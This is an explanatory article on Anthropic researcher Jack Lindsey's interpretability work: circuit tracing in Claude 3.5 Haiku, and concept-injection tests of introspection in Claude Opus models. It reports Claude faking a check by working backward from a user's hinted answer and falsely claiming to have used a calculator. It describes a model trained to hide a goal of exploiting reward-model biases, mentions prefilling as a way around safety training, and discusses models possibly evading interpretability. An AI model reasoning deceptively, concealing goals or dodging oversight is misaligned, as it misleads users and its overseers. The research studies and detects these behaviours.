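# Jack Lindsey's interviews and talks on how Claude thinks

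## Jack Lindsey's work and how circuit tracing looks inside Claude

Jack Lindsey is a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. He works on interpretability, which tries to explain how such models turn input text into output text. He leads Anthropic's "model psych" team and was lead contributor to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which he, Wes Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at some of its answers. Since 2025 he has also described this research to general audiences in a video, press interviews and podcasts. Much of what he tells them is based on a few techniques for recording and altering a model's internal activity.

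### From animal brains to language models

Lindsey earned degrees in mathematics and computer science at Stanford, then studied computational neuroscience at Columbia University under Ashok Litwin-Kumar from 2019 to 2023, according to Krell Institute fellowship records. The student projects he listed in the Simons Foundation's *Jack Lindsey* included models of how skills move into long-term memory and of dopamine's role in learning, in insects and mammals.

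He explained the change of field in *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey*, a podcast he recorded in April 2026 with his father, Brink Lindsey of the Niskanen Center. He had joined Anthropic about two years earlier, largely for practical reasons. A researcher can record every artificial neuron in a language model all the time and repeat any task as often as necessary, whereas someone studying an animal can measure only a limited number of neurons for a limited time and has to coax the animal into doing the task. Even with this access to models, Lindsey says, researchers do not really understand what goes on inside them, which suggests that a shortage of recordings is only part of what makes brains hard to explain.

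Lindsey draws only a limited comparison between brains and language models. When his father asked how studying brains qualified him to study language models, he answered, "I'm not sure it does," and then named one similarity, which is that in both, many simple units in a network jointly produce behaviour. The units and their connections differ a great deal in their details.

Lindsey says that if interpretability is like neuroscience, his team works on the border between cognitive neuroscience and psychology. In *Jack Lindsey*, a short biography for the research programme MATS, he lists the team's subjects as introspection, situational awareness, personas and representations of emotion. The team also audits Anthropic's models, looking in their internal activity for signs of deception or of awareness that they are being tested.

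### Tokens, layers, features and steering

A neural network learns from examples to turn inputs into outputs. An older image classifier, for instance, took a picture and produced a label such as "cat". A language model takes a sequence of tokens, pieces of text that correspond roughly to words, and predicts the next token. Any ordinary text supplies examples, because each word is the correct continuation of the words before it. To write a whole answer, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

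Lindsey agrees with some critics that a language model is "just" predicting the next token, in the sense that a musician is just playing the next note, which may take a good deal of practice and thinking ahead. His evidence is an experiment on rhyming poems, in which Claude's internal activity reflected a possible rhyme before it began the line.

Claude turns input into output through a series of layers, each of which transforms the results of earlier layers and passes them on. The model's activation at a given layer and position in the text is the set of activity levels of the neurons there. Anthropic can record all of these levels while Claude works, but they are hard to interpret because a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things.

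Emmanuel Ameisen, a colleague of Lindsey's, explained the likely reason in *The Utility of Interpretability*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose it has two neurons and five concepts. The neurons' activity defines a point on a plane, and the model can give each concept its own direction on that plane, like the spokes of a wheel. Each concept then corresponds to a direction rather than to a single neuron. Interpretability researchers call such a direction a feature. To find features, they train a second network to expand the activations into a much longer list of candidates and then rebuild the original activations from that list. A penalty during training keeps only a few candidates active at once.

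Once researchers have found a feature, they can strengthen or weaken it while the model runs, a technique called steering. The best-known demonstration is Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024). In Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a combination of neurons that became active at any mention or picture of San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge. They strengthened it and put the altered model online for 24 hours. When someone asked how to spend $10, the model responded with advice to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. The researchers had changed only its internal activity, without instructing it to talk about bridges or training it on extra text about them. Even this feature's label was approximate, and Ameisen recalled that the team later came to see the feature as something closer to awe at the bridge's beauty.

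Steering a feature shows that it affects the output, but not what activated it or which other features carried its effect. Ameisen compared what researchers knew at that stage to a brain scan, because they had a list of things that were active at some point but didn't know how one led to another.

### Circuit tracing step by step

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for mapping those connections. It appeared on 27 March 2025, the same day as the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

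The researchers begin by building a replacement model. Claude is a transformer. Its attention layers move information between positions in the text, and its other layers, called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), process the information at each position. The team trained a substitute for the MLPs, made up of units called features. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Training minimised the squared difference between the substitute's output and the real MLP output, plus a penalty that grows with the activity of the features. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

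The copy is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add "error nodes" that supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also freeze the attention patterns at the values they recorded from Claude. The corrected model then gives exactly Claude's output on that prompt. Because these corrections guarantee the match, it is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

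Next comes the attribution graph, a diagram of influences for one prompt and one output token. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. With attention frozen, the direct influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

influence of s on t = (activation of s) × (connection weight from s to t)

A feature's total input is the sum of the influences on it. Even a short prompt can produce millions of these influences, so an algorithm estimates how much each node affects the output along all paths and deletes the nodes with little effect. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the share of behaviour the graph explains by about 20%.

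The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. Researchers label the features by reading passages of text in which they are active, then group related ones by hand into "supernodes". In one prompt about an acronym, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three as one. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered the cases they needed.

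A graph is only a hypothesis about Claude, because it describes the replacement model. To test it, the researchers suppress or activate a group of features in the real model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues settled on their feature labels and groupings before measuring these effects. They give most weight to changes in the output, because the way they intervene guarantees some of the agreement among internal features.

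### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues use an unfinished sentence as their introductory example, "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. A language model might skip the first step if it had memorised the ending of a similar sentence during training.

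In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital" because it makes the model more likely to output the name of a capital. The Texas group and the "say a capital" group together activate "say Austin".

The team then tested each link in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features reduced activity in the Texas and "say Austin" groups but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. Claude named other state capitals instead. Suppressing "capital" reduced activity in "say a capital" but left Texas largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

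In the most telling test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features, and activated the California ones. Claude answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, although the prompt still said Dallas. Some swaps with places that are not US states also worked but required a stronger intervention, perhaps because such places fit less naturally into the mechanism.

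The swap is good evidence that the Texas step helps determine the answer. It does not show that the step is the only route, and the graph also contains direct links from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues therefore conclude that real two-step reasoning coexists with a shortcut. Anthropic's version for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), is less careful. It describes the model as combining independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response" and leaves out the shortcut.

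### What the method misses

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published cases, including Dallas, from those successes. Such a case shows that a mechanism exists in Claude 3.5 Haiku but gives little idea of how often the model uses it. The work is also slow, taking a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words, by Anthropic's estimate.

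The method's largest gap was attention. Because it freezes attention patterns, the 2025 graphs show what information moved between positions but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, which Claude correctly answers with "B", for 1945. The graph traces the answer to a feature active just after the letter B but does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The team has since extended its graphs to cover attention, though many questions about it remain open.

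Error nodes can hide just as much. When the researchers used scrambled spelling to ask Claude for malware, it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

A deeper problem is that the replacement may reproduce Claude's activations through a different computation from the one Claude uses. In a small 18-layer research model, the replacement without error corrections chose the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases. That figure describes only the small model, and the largest replacement for Claude had nearly twice as much reconstruction error (21.7% against 11.5%). In further tests, the original and the replacement responded to the same disturbance in reasonably similar ways one layer later, but their responses diverged over the following layers. The replacement's design can also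 make a computation look shorter than it is. On a prompt that paired Zagreb with Croatia and asked for Copenhagen's counterpart, a simpler layer-by-layer replacement showed a chain of seven Copenhagen steps, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at the first layer. The cross-layer diagram would be wrong if Claude does take those seven steps.

These gaps matter most for safety. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding nothing alarming would be only modest evidence that a model is safe, since the method could easily have missed the problem. They described the method as a "stepping stone" and expected to publish significantly different ones later. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind collaborated on replications and extensions, which they published through Neuronpedia, an interpretability website.

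### The shift by 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from the goal that circuit tracing served. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by taking them apart into components. Over the past year, it had turned towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gives is that newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have misbehaved in real incidents, and investigators need to know what drove the model's decisions.

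In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Kit Fraser-Taliente, Subhash Kantamneni, Lindsey and others trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description. Researchers can read the descriptions directly, without the hours of work on a graph that the earlier method required. Anthropic used the new method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Because the training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward truthful descriptions, the team checked its audit findings by other methods.

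Fundamental understanding is still a distant goal. Josh Batson, a senior co-author of both 2025 papers, said in the abstract of his talk *Interpretability* (2026) that the field still lacks a strong theory of why training produces the structures his team finds.

### Lindsey's public appearances

- **2025:** a video discussion from Anthropic with Batson and Ameisen, about how Claude plans, calculates and explains itself.
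- **Autumn 2025:** press interviews about his paper on introspection, which tested whether Claude notices a concept that researchers have planted in its activations.
- **April 2026:** the podcast with Brink Lindsey, recorded on 7 April and released on 23 April.
- **2026:** other podcasts and interviews, on Claude's character, emotions and unspoken thoughts.

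## The 2025 discussions of how Claude plans, calculates and explains itself

On 15 August 2025 Anthropic published a video titled "Interpretability: Understanding how AI models think", in which Stuart Ritchie of its research communications team questions Lindsey, Batson and Ameisen. According to digifella's written summary, *Anthropic Discussion about how LLM think* (2026), Ritchie begins by asking whether people who use a language model are talking to a glorified autocomplete, a kind of search engine, or something that thinks, perhaps even as a person does. The panel's main examples come from the March 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

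### Planning a rhyme

The panel compared training with evolution. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction, but people pursue many other things and don't usually think of their lives in those terms. The panel argued that training a model to predict the next word can similarly give it intermediate goals that help with prediction. Strad, a viewer who wrote about the video on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of working out what the user wants.

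The best evidence for this claim is a couplet. Researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team expected to find that Claude wrote the second line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end. Anthropic says they had set out to show that Claude did not plan ahead.

In the attribution graph, however, important features were active at the line break, before Claude wrote any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The rabbit features contributed to the last word and to earlier words in the line. For example, they activated features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the rabbit features, Claude chose a different transition that suited "habit".

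The team also replaced the planned word. When they activated a feature for "green" at the line break, Claude wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The same change at any other token had no effect on the ending. They then tried "rabbit" and "green" on a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the new word in 70% of cases. (One of the published success cases actually ends in "hare".)

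These tests are strong evidence that activity at the line break shapes the whole line. It is less clear how often Claude plans like this. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, and could not tell whether Claude had improvised the rest or their method had missed the plan. Anthropic describes Claude as planning "many words ahead", but in this couplet the goal is only seven words away. This shows that a model can have an intermediate goal, but it is little evidence about goals that last for a whole conversation or task.

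Lindsey used the same couplet in April 2026 to explain his comparison with a musician who is "just" playing the next note. An improviser would be a closer match than a pianist with a score, who already knows every note to come, because Claude had two candidate endings and had not yet composed the line. Batson told Lawfare that the model had learned to plan its poems "even though we never told it to do that".

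### One addition feature with many uses

The panel also argued that Claude reuses computations across different kinds of text, which would be more efficient than memorising each answer. Their main example was a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9.

Lindsey and colleagues found this feature when they traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. Claude uses two paths in parallel. One estimates that the answer is somewhere near 92. The other works out only the last digit. In this second path, the "6 plus 9" feature acts like an entry in a memorised addition table and leads to features for numbers that end in 5. Together the two paths give 95.

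The same feature was active in passages with no visible sum. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, at the point where Claude had to predict the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so the calculation is:

year = 1959 + volume number = 1959 + 36 = 1995

Another example was an old table of astronomical measurements. The earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and Claude predicted that one starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45.

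The team tested whether Claude had used addition to predict the year in the *Polymer* citation or had memorised it. They replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A memorised date should not change to match the new sum. The researchers still don't know how Claude recognises that a citation calls for addition.

Claude can also use a sum as an intermediate step. To complete "(4 + 5) * 3", it has to calculate 9 without giving 9 as the answer. By default, the features for 4 + 5 push Claude towards "9". When other features indicate a further step, the features for 4 + 5 also feed into the calculation of 27.

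The panel made a similar point about languages. In the study, Claude gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers assigned 27 features to the shared part of the process, and 20 of them were active in all three languages. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and Claude responded with a synonym in the language of each prompt.

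Anthropic has suggested that Claude has a kind of universal "language of thought". The study supports a more limited version of that claim. Only 10 of the 27 features were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs, and English was still the default language for output.

### Claude's account of its own arithmetic

After Claude answered 95, the researchers asked how it got there. It said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. But the attribution graph for that conversation contained the same parallel paths as before.

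Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to do arithmetic separately from learning to explain it. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written. Its method of calculating developed during training because it produced correct answers, and Claude had no written description of that method to imitate.

Lindsey discussed the mismatch in *Can a Chatbot be Conscious?*, a Scientific American article about Claude 4. "But maybe humans don't really know how they do math in their heads either," he said. This is a fair warning against holding Claude to a standard that people don't meet, but it doesn't make Claude's explanation any more useful for learning how it calculates. Lindsey also said it was hard to draw a causal flowchart even for why the model knew that 2 + 3 = 5.

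Lindsey was more sceptical of what Claude says about conscious experience. He guessed that Claude was "more likely than not" making things up, though he added that researchers were starting to be able to test this. His introspection experiments, published that autumn, were one such test.

### Working backwards from a hint

Claude does little harm when it gets a sum right but misdescribes how it did the calculation. The panel was more concerned about cases where a user asks Claude to check an answer and the checking is fake.

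In the study, the researchers gave Claude a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. Claude can't calculate that cosine directly. The prompt also said that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote what looked like a solution, giving the cosine as 0.8 and multiplying it by 5 to get 4. The attribution graph showed that Claude had worked backward from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8.

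Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved Claude away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the number in the hint, Claude's reasoning consistently ended at the new number.

They compared this with an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64. There the graph showed Claude finding the square root of 64, as it said in its written reasoning. Altering the hint did not change the final answer, although Claude sometimes second-guessed itself on the way. Written reasoning can therefore be faithful on one problem but not on another that looks similar to the reader.

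When given no hint, Claude claimed to have used a calculator to work out the cosine. It had no calculator, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation, though they could not rule out one that their method had missed. They call Claude's claim "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making a statement without caring whether it is true.

The panel said that when Claude was given a hint, it was bullshitting with an "ulterior motive", to confirm what the user wanted. The evidence for this motive is weaker than the evidence that Claude reasoned backwards. The graph shows that the answer depended on the hint, but not why Claude used it. Lindsey and colleagues thought that features related to flattery might be involved, but their method could not show this. The panel also offered a simpler explanation, that a suggested answer is often right in the conversations a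 model learns to predict, so relying on it is a good way to guess the next word. This becomes a problem when the model is supposed to check the suggestion.

### Lie detectors

If unfaithful reasoning has recognisable signs, researchers could perhaps build a lie detector for language models. Lindsey and colleagues proposed looking for signs that hold across many prompts and could be used to classify reasoning automatically. Their own examples fell well short of this. They chose somewhat artificial problems and already had a clear guess about what they would find.

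A lie detector for people is meant to catch someone who knows the truth and says something else. In the cosine problem, Claude apparently didn't know the correct answer, so a detector that looked for hidden knowledge could miss the fake calculation.

Another experiment in the study examined behaviour closer to lying. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They had also penalised it for mentioning those biases, so it did not reveal the goal when asked. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the biases that was active in all 100 short dialogue prompts they tried, but in only one when they removed the dialogue format. The model often added an unrequested verse to the end of a poem, because it had learned that reward models scored this highly. Suppressing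 the bias features reduced the probability of such an ending from about 48% to about 12%. This shows that researchers can detect an undisclosed goal inside a model, though here they knew which goal to look for.

Lindsey returned to the case for interpretability in a live conversation with Tom McGrath, chief scientist and co-founder of the interpretability company Goodfire. Nnamdi Iregbulem, a partner at the investment firm Lightspeed, spoke with them at the firm's San Francisco offices. Lightspeed's *Generative Now* released the recording on 2 October 2025 as "Inside the Black Box: The Urgency of AI Interpretability".

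### Why Claude sometimes invents an answer

Fake checking and hallucination (stating something false as if it were a fact) both result from a habit of guessing. The panel traced both to training, because a model that has to predict the next word must always guess, even when it lacks the information to guess correctly.

Lindsey and colleagues demonstrated this with the name Michael Batkin, which Claude did not recognise. When they gave Claude the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, it wrote "Pickleball". When they asked in a normal conversation what sport he played, Claude apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. Later training had taught the Assistant character to decline such questions.

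The panel attributed this to two systems, one that produces an answer and another that estimates whether the model knows the answer. In the attribution graphs, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever Claude is in a conversation. Features for familiar people and known answers suppress this group, so Claude answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

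The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because Claude recognised his name, and they partly suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned the known-answer features down far enough, Claude declined to answer. It also declined, without intervention, when asked for a paper by Batson, whose name it did not recognise.

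Claude seems to have treated a familiar name as if it knew what the person had written. This explanation of the Karpathy error is convincing, but the researchers had found only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the natural activity. The explanation also doesn't cover every false answer. A model could repeat a common mistake from its training text about a subject it knows well without the "do I know this?" check stopping it.

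As remedies, the panel discussed a more accurate check and better communication between the two systems. Both have drawbacks, since a more cautious model may decline questions it could have answered, and checking takes up capacity the model could otherwise use to work on the answer.

### Biology with an unreliable microscope

The panel said researchers understand so little of this that studying language models was like doing biology before anyone had discovered cells or DNA. Ameisen also accepted the comparison with biology in an interview with O'Reilly. The comparison is apt mainly because nobody designed Claude's methods of adding or rhyming, so researchers have to discover them, much as biologists have to work out what an organ does.

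The historical part of the comparison is more doubtful, because it implies that language models have basic units that researchers only need to find. Lindsey and colleagues had proposed features as these units and compared them to cells, but warned that features, unlike cells, are not well defined.

The panel compared their tools to a microscope that works about 20% of the time, which is close to the study's own estimate of a quarter of prompts. Even a successful graph covers only a small fraction of the computation, so the figure does not mean that researchers understand 20% of what Claude does. An attribution graph can also look clear and still be wrong, which makes its failures harder to notice than the blur of a badly focused microscope.

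### Whether Claude "thinks"

The panel answered Ritchie's opening question by saying that Claude does think, if thinking means combining information over a series of steps that can lead to surprising results. They considered whether it thinks like a human to be largely a practical question about when people can rely on their experience of other people to predict what Claude will do.

They considered comparing models with computer programs and with "little people". The program comparison fits the addition feature quite well, since Claude uses it in many contexts, much as a program can call one function from many places. But no programmer wrote or documented the feature. Thinking of models as little people is useful in conversation. If a user is rude to Claude, it may talk back, as one would expect from a system that has learned to simulate dialogue between people. But this comparison is a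 poor guide to how Claude works inside, and would probably lead someone to believe, wrongly, that Claude had carried the 1 when adding.

Critics object that words such as "thinking" encourage this kind of mistake. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Scientific American that people readily project minds, and even consciousness, onto systems that use language, but not onto AlphaFold, a sophisticated AI system that predicts the structure of proteins. In StationLM's *Does Claude Have Private Thoughts?*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport made a related complaint about a 2026 Anthropic paper. Anthropic had described Claude as thinking about concepts without writing them down. Newport replied that all deep neural networks process information internally in this way, and accused those who publicise the technology of choosing their words to unsettle people.

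The panel had already conceded part of this, saying that the field lacked the right language for what models do and had to borrow from other fields in the meantime. For cases that researchers do understand, such as adding two numbers, the panel suggested looking at how the model does it and then deciding whether to call that thinking. They did not claim that Claude was conscious, and Scientific American reported that neither Lindsey nor Batson was convinced that it had shown genuine consciousness.

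That is a reasonable defence of calling processes like planning a rhyme "thinking", since researchers have identified the steps and changed the result by altering them. It is less helpful to viewers who won't read the study, because they will probably assume, as people usually do, that someone who thinks can also explain roughly how they reached an answer. Claude's explanations of the sum and the cosine both show that this assumption can't be relied on.

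## The introspection interviews of autumn 2025 and later tests of their claims

Lindsey's study of introspection grew partly out of Golden Gate Claude, a model that Anthropic had steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge. The model mostly behaved as if nothing were odd. But when a user asked for an apple pie recipe that left out the bridge, it gave a few steps, predicted that the bridge would come into view after 30 minutes of baking, and then wrote "Whoops, let me start over". According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, Lindsey wondered whether a model that could notice its own strange output could also detect the internal activity behind it.

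The recipe example can't settle this, because Claude could have spotted the mistake by rereading its text, as anyone else could. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey designed a test that distinguishes introspection from rereading. He discussed the results with VentureBeat, Transformer and Axios that autumn.

### What Lindsey counts as introspection

The first three of Lindsey's four conditions for introspective awareness apply to a model's description of its internal state. First, the description has to be accurate. Second, it has to depend on that state, so that a different state would lead to a different description. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it was trained to say so doesn't meet this condition. Third, the state has to influence the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written.

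The last condition is the hardest to test. If researchers stimulate neurons that make a model likely to say "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about", as most answers would, and then add "love" only because that word has become more probable. Lindsey requires the model to have registered that it has a thought about love before or while it reports the thought. He acknowledges that he has only indirect evidence of this. He asks the model whether it notices anything unexpected, since making "love" more probable doesn't by itself produce the answer "yes".

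### Concept injection step by step

The first step is to find an activation pattern for a known concept. Lindsey gave the model a request such as "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activation just before it answered. He did the same for 100 other words, took the average and subtracted it:

concept vector = activation for "bread" − average activation for the other words

For some published examples, he compared two prompts that differed in one respect. The "betrayal" vector came from comparing a sentence in which someone kept a friend's secret with one in which they didn't.

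He then added the vector to the model's activations at a chosen layer:

new activation = original activation + strength × concept vector

In the prompt, the user claimed to be an interpretability researcher who could inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and would do so on half of the trials. The user then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued while the model answered.

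Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. To succeed, an answer had to be coherent, claim that there was an injected thought and identify the concept. It also had to make the claim before mentioning the concept, because a model that had already written about bread, for example, could infer from its own words that a thought about bread had been injected.

With 50 concepts, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. Lindsey ran 50 trials at each setting, so that is about ten successes, and choosing the best of many settings tends to inflate the result slightly. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect one. Guessing can't explain the successes, because the model also had to name the right concept.

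In one failed trial Lindsey describes, injecting the "ocean" vector clearly affected Claude's output, but Claude did not report the injection. It answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high injection strengths, the concept dominated the output, and Claude wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it or produced garbled text.

Lindsey also checked whether injection makes Claude more likely to answer yes to any question. He injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, such as whether Australia is larger than Asia, and Claude did not say yes more often. Another possibility is that injection creates an urge to mention the injected concept, such as bread, and that claiming to detect a thought is the easiest way to do so. To test this, he changed the prompt so that Claude could talk about a concept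 of its choice if it detected nothing, and the success rate hardly changed.

| Condition (Claude Opus 4.1) | Result |
|---|---|
| No injection | No detections in 100 trials |
| Concept vector, best layer and strength | About 20% success |
| Same, with the option to discuss any concept | 18% success in 50 trials |
| Random vector at about four times the strength | 9 detections in 100 trials |
| Concept vector, but Claude is only asked if it is experiencing anything unusual | 2 suggestive answers in 50 trials |

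The last row shows how much the explanation in the prompt matters. Without that explanation, injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but hardly any of those answers identified the injected concept.

### Thoughts, text and intentions

Lindsey's second experiment tested whether Claude confuses an injected concept with something it has read. He gave it a sentence and injected an unrelated concept, such as "bread", over the sentence's words. In separate trials he asked Claude to repeat the sentence or to say what word it thought about while reading. Every model did both well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Lindsey did not find this very surprising, because earlier research had found that middle layers hold more abstract information than the input text. Removing "Answer immediately" from the prompt made the Opus models much worse at the task.

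The third experiment used prefilling, a feature that lets users write part of Claude's answer and is sometimes used to get around safety training. Lindsey asked Claude what word came to mind when it read a sentence, and inserted a random word as its answer. He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude usually called it an accident. But if he had injected the concept of that word while Claude read the sentence, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word, and in the published examples it invented a reason for choosing it. Injecting the concept after the prefilled word did not have this effect.

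The prefilling result may be the paper's most persuasive, because nobody had told Claude about injected thoughts. Claude appears to check the prefilled word against what it had been about to say, which would also help it defend against prefilling. The effect was strongest just over halfway through the model, at a different layer from the first two experiments. Lindsey concluded that Claude introspects through several separate mechanisms rather than a single faculty.

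In the fourth experiment, Lindsey asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. Their activations moved towards the aquarium vector. The shift was smaller when he told the models not to think about aquariums, but still larger than for words he had not mentioned. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as an instruction. In Opus 4 and 4.1 the pattern faded by the final layer, so it had practically no effect on what they wrote. This shows some control over internal activity, but he notes that such control may not require introspective awareness.

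### What Lindsey told reporters

"The striking thing is that the model has this one step of meta," Lindsey told VentureBeat. He explained that Claude knew it was thinking about "betrayal" and was not just repeating the word. He had not expected this ability in a model that had not been explicitly trained for it.

Lindsey also said that for every result, he knew of "some boring linear algebra mechanism" that could produce it. For instance, a network could learn to respond when its activations differ from what is normal for the context. That fits his definition of introspection, which doesn't specify a mechanism, but it makes a general ability to examine one's own thoughts a much less likely explanation. His paper says the most ordinary explanation is a collection of narrow circuits, some of which probably developed for other purposes.

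Lindsey described the test as "on hard mode" because Claude had never encountered such injections in training and had to detect them in a single forward pass (one run through its layers). But the prompt told Claude what might happen, how often, and what to look for, and without that help it almost never succeeded.

Lindsey said that, for now, "you should not trust models when they tell you about their reasoning". The study had only persuaded him not to dismiss such reports outright, since they can sometimes be accurate. Even when Claude answered correctly, most of its answer was unverified. The experiment could confirm that Claude had detected something and named the right concept, but not that the injected thought felt intrusive or stood out unnaturally, as Claude said. Detecting an injected concept also doesn't show that Claude can explain how it reached a decision. It often can't, as with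 its false account of carrying the 1.

Lindsey still saw introspection as a promising route to transparency, because anyone can ask a model a question but very few people can trace its circuits. He expected that training models to introspect could make them much better at it. The danger is that a model that knows more about its own workings could also hide more. Asked whether sophisticated models might try to evade interpretability researchers, he called this a possible concern but said the positives significantly outweighed it. He told Transformer that it is also dangerous when one part of a model does something harmful without the rest knowing.

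That argument depends on being able to check what models report. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, agreed that good introspection could be very useful but warned that it might also make models "better at being unsafe". Lindsey's paper suggests that interpretability researchers may eventually spend more of their time building lie detectors to check models' accounts of themselves.

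### Whether there is a trend

VentureBeat reported that the research "reveals a clear trend" towards better introspection in more intelligent models, but Lindsey told Transformer that "there's not a clear trend line."

His data support the more cautious statement. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best at detecting injected concepts, but among the other models performance did not correlate strongly with capability. Opus 4 and 4.1 are also successive versions of one model, so they are hardly independent evidence. Post-training also affected the results. Models that had only learned to predict text raised many false alarms and did no better than chance overall, while some older models did better in versions trained to avoid refusals. Even so, VentureBeat had some basis for its wording, because Lindsey suggests in the paper that general intelligence helps introspection, and he ends by calling for close monitoring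 of "the trend toward greater introspective capacity".

Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025) was further from the evidence when it reported that models answer questions about their internal states "with surprising accuracy". Claude failed four out of five trials even under the most favourable conditions.

### Consciousness

Lindsey told Axios that he avoids the phrase "self-awareness" because of its science-fiction connotations. He also said that people who talk to a language model are talking to a character it plays. This makes it harder to tell whether Claude is reporting the model's states or the character's, and his paper leaves open how far models connect their internal states with the Assistant character in particular.

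The paper advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from the results. It distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, or raw experience, from access consciousness, which means having information available for reasoning and report. Lindsey thinks one could arguably read the results as evidence of access consciousness, but they don't address phenomenal consciousness directly. (The same distinction came up again over J-space, the small internal workspace described in Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026).)

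Theories of consciousness also differ on how much introspection matters. On higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the mind represents itself as being in it, so firm evidence for Lindsey's fourth condition would be important. Someone who thinks consciousness requires a biological brain could accept every result in the paper without changing their view on whether Claude is conscious.

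### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

By November 2026, other researchers had spent a year testing whether Lindsey's result really was introspection. They mostly used open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. That month, Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) said the result had "looked a lot like introspection".

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Neither model reported an injection in trials without one. In trials with an injection, excluding incoherent answers, Qwen claimed to detect something up to 53.9% of the time, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time. Llama's highest figures were 31.7% and 12.9%.

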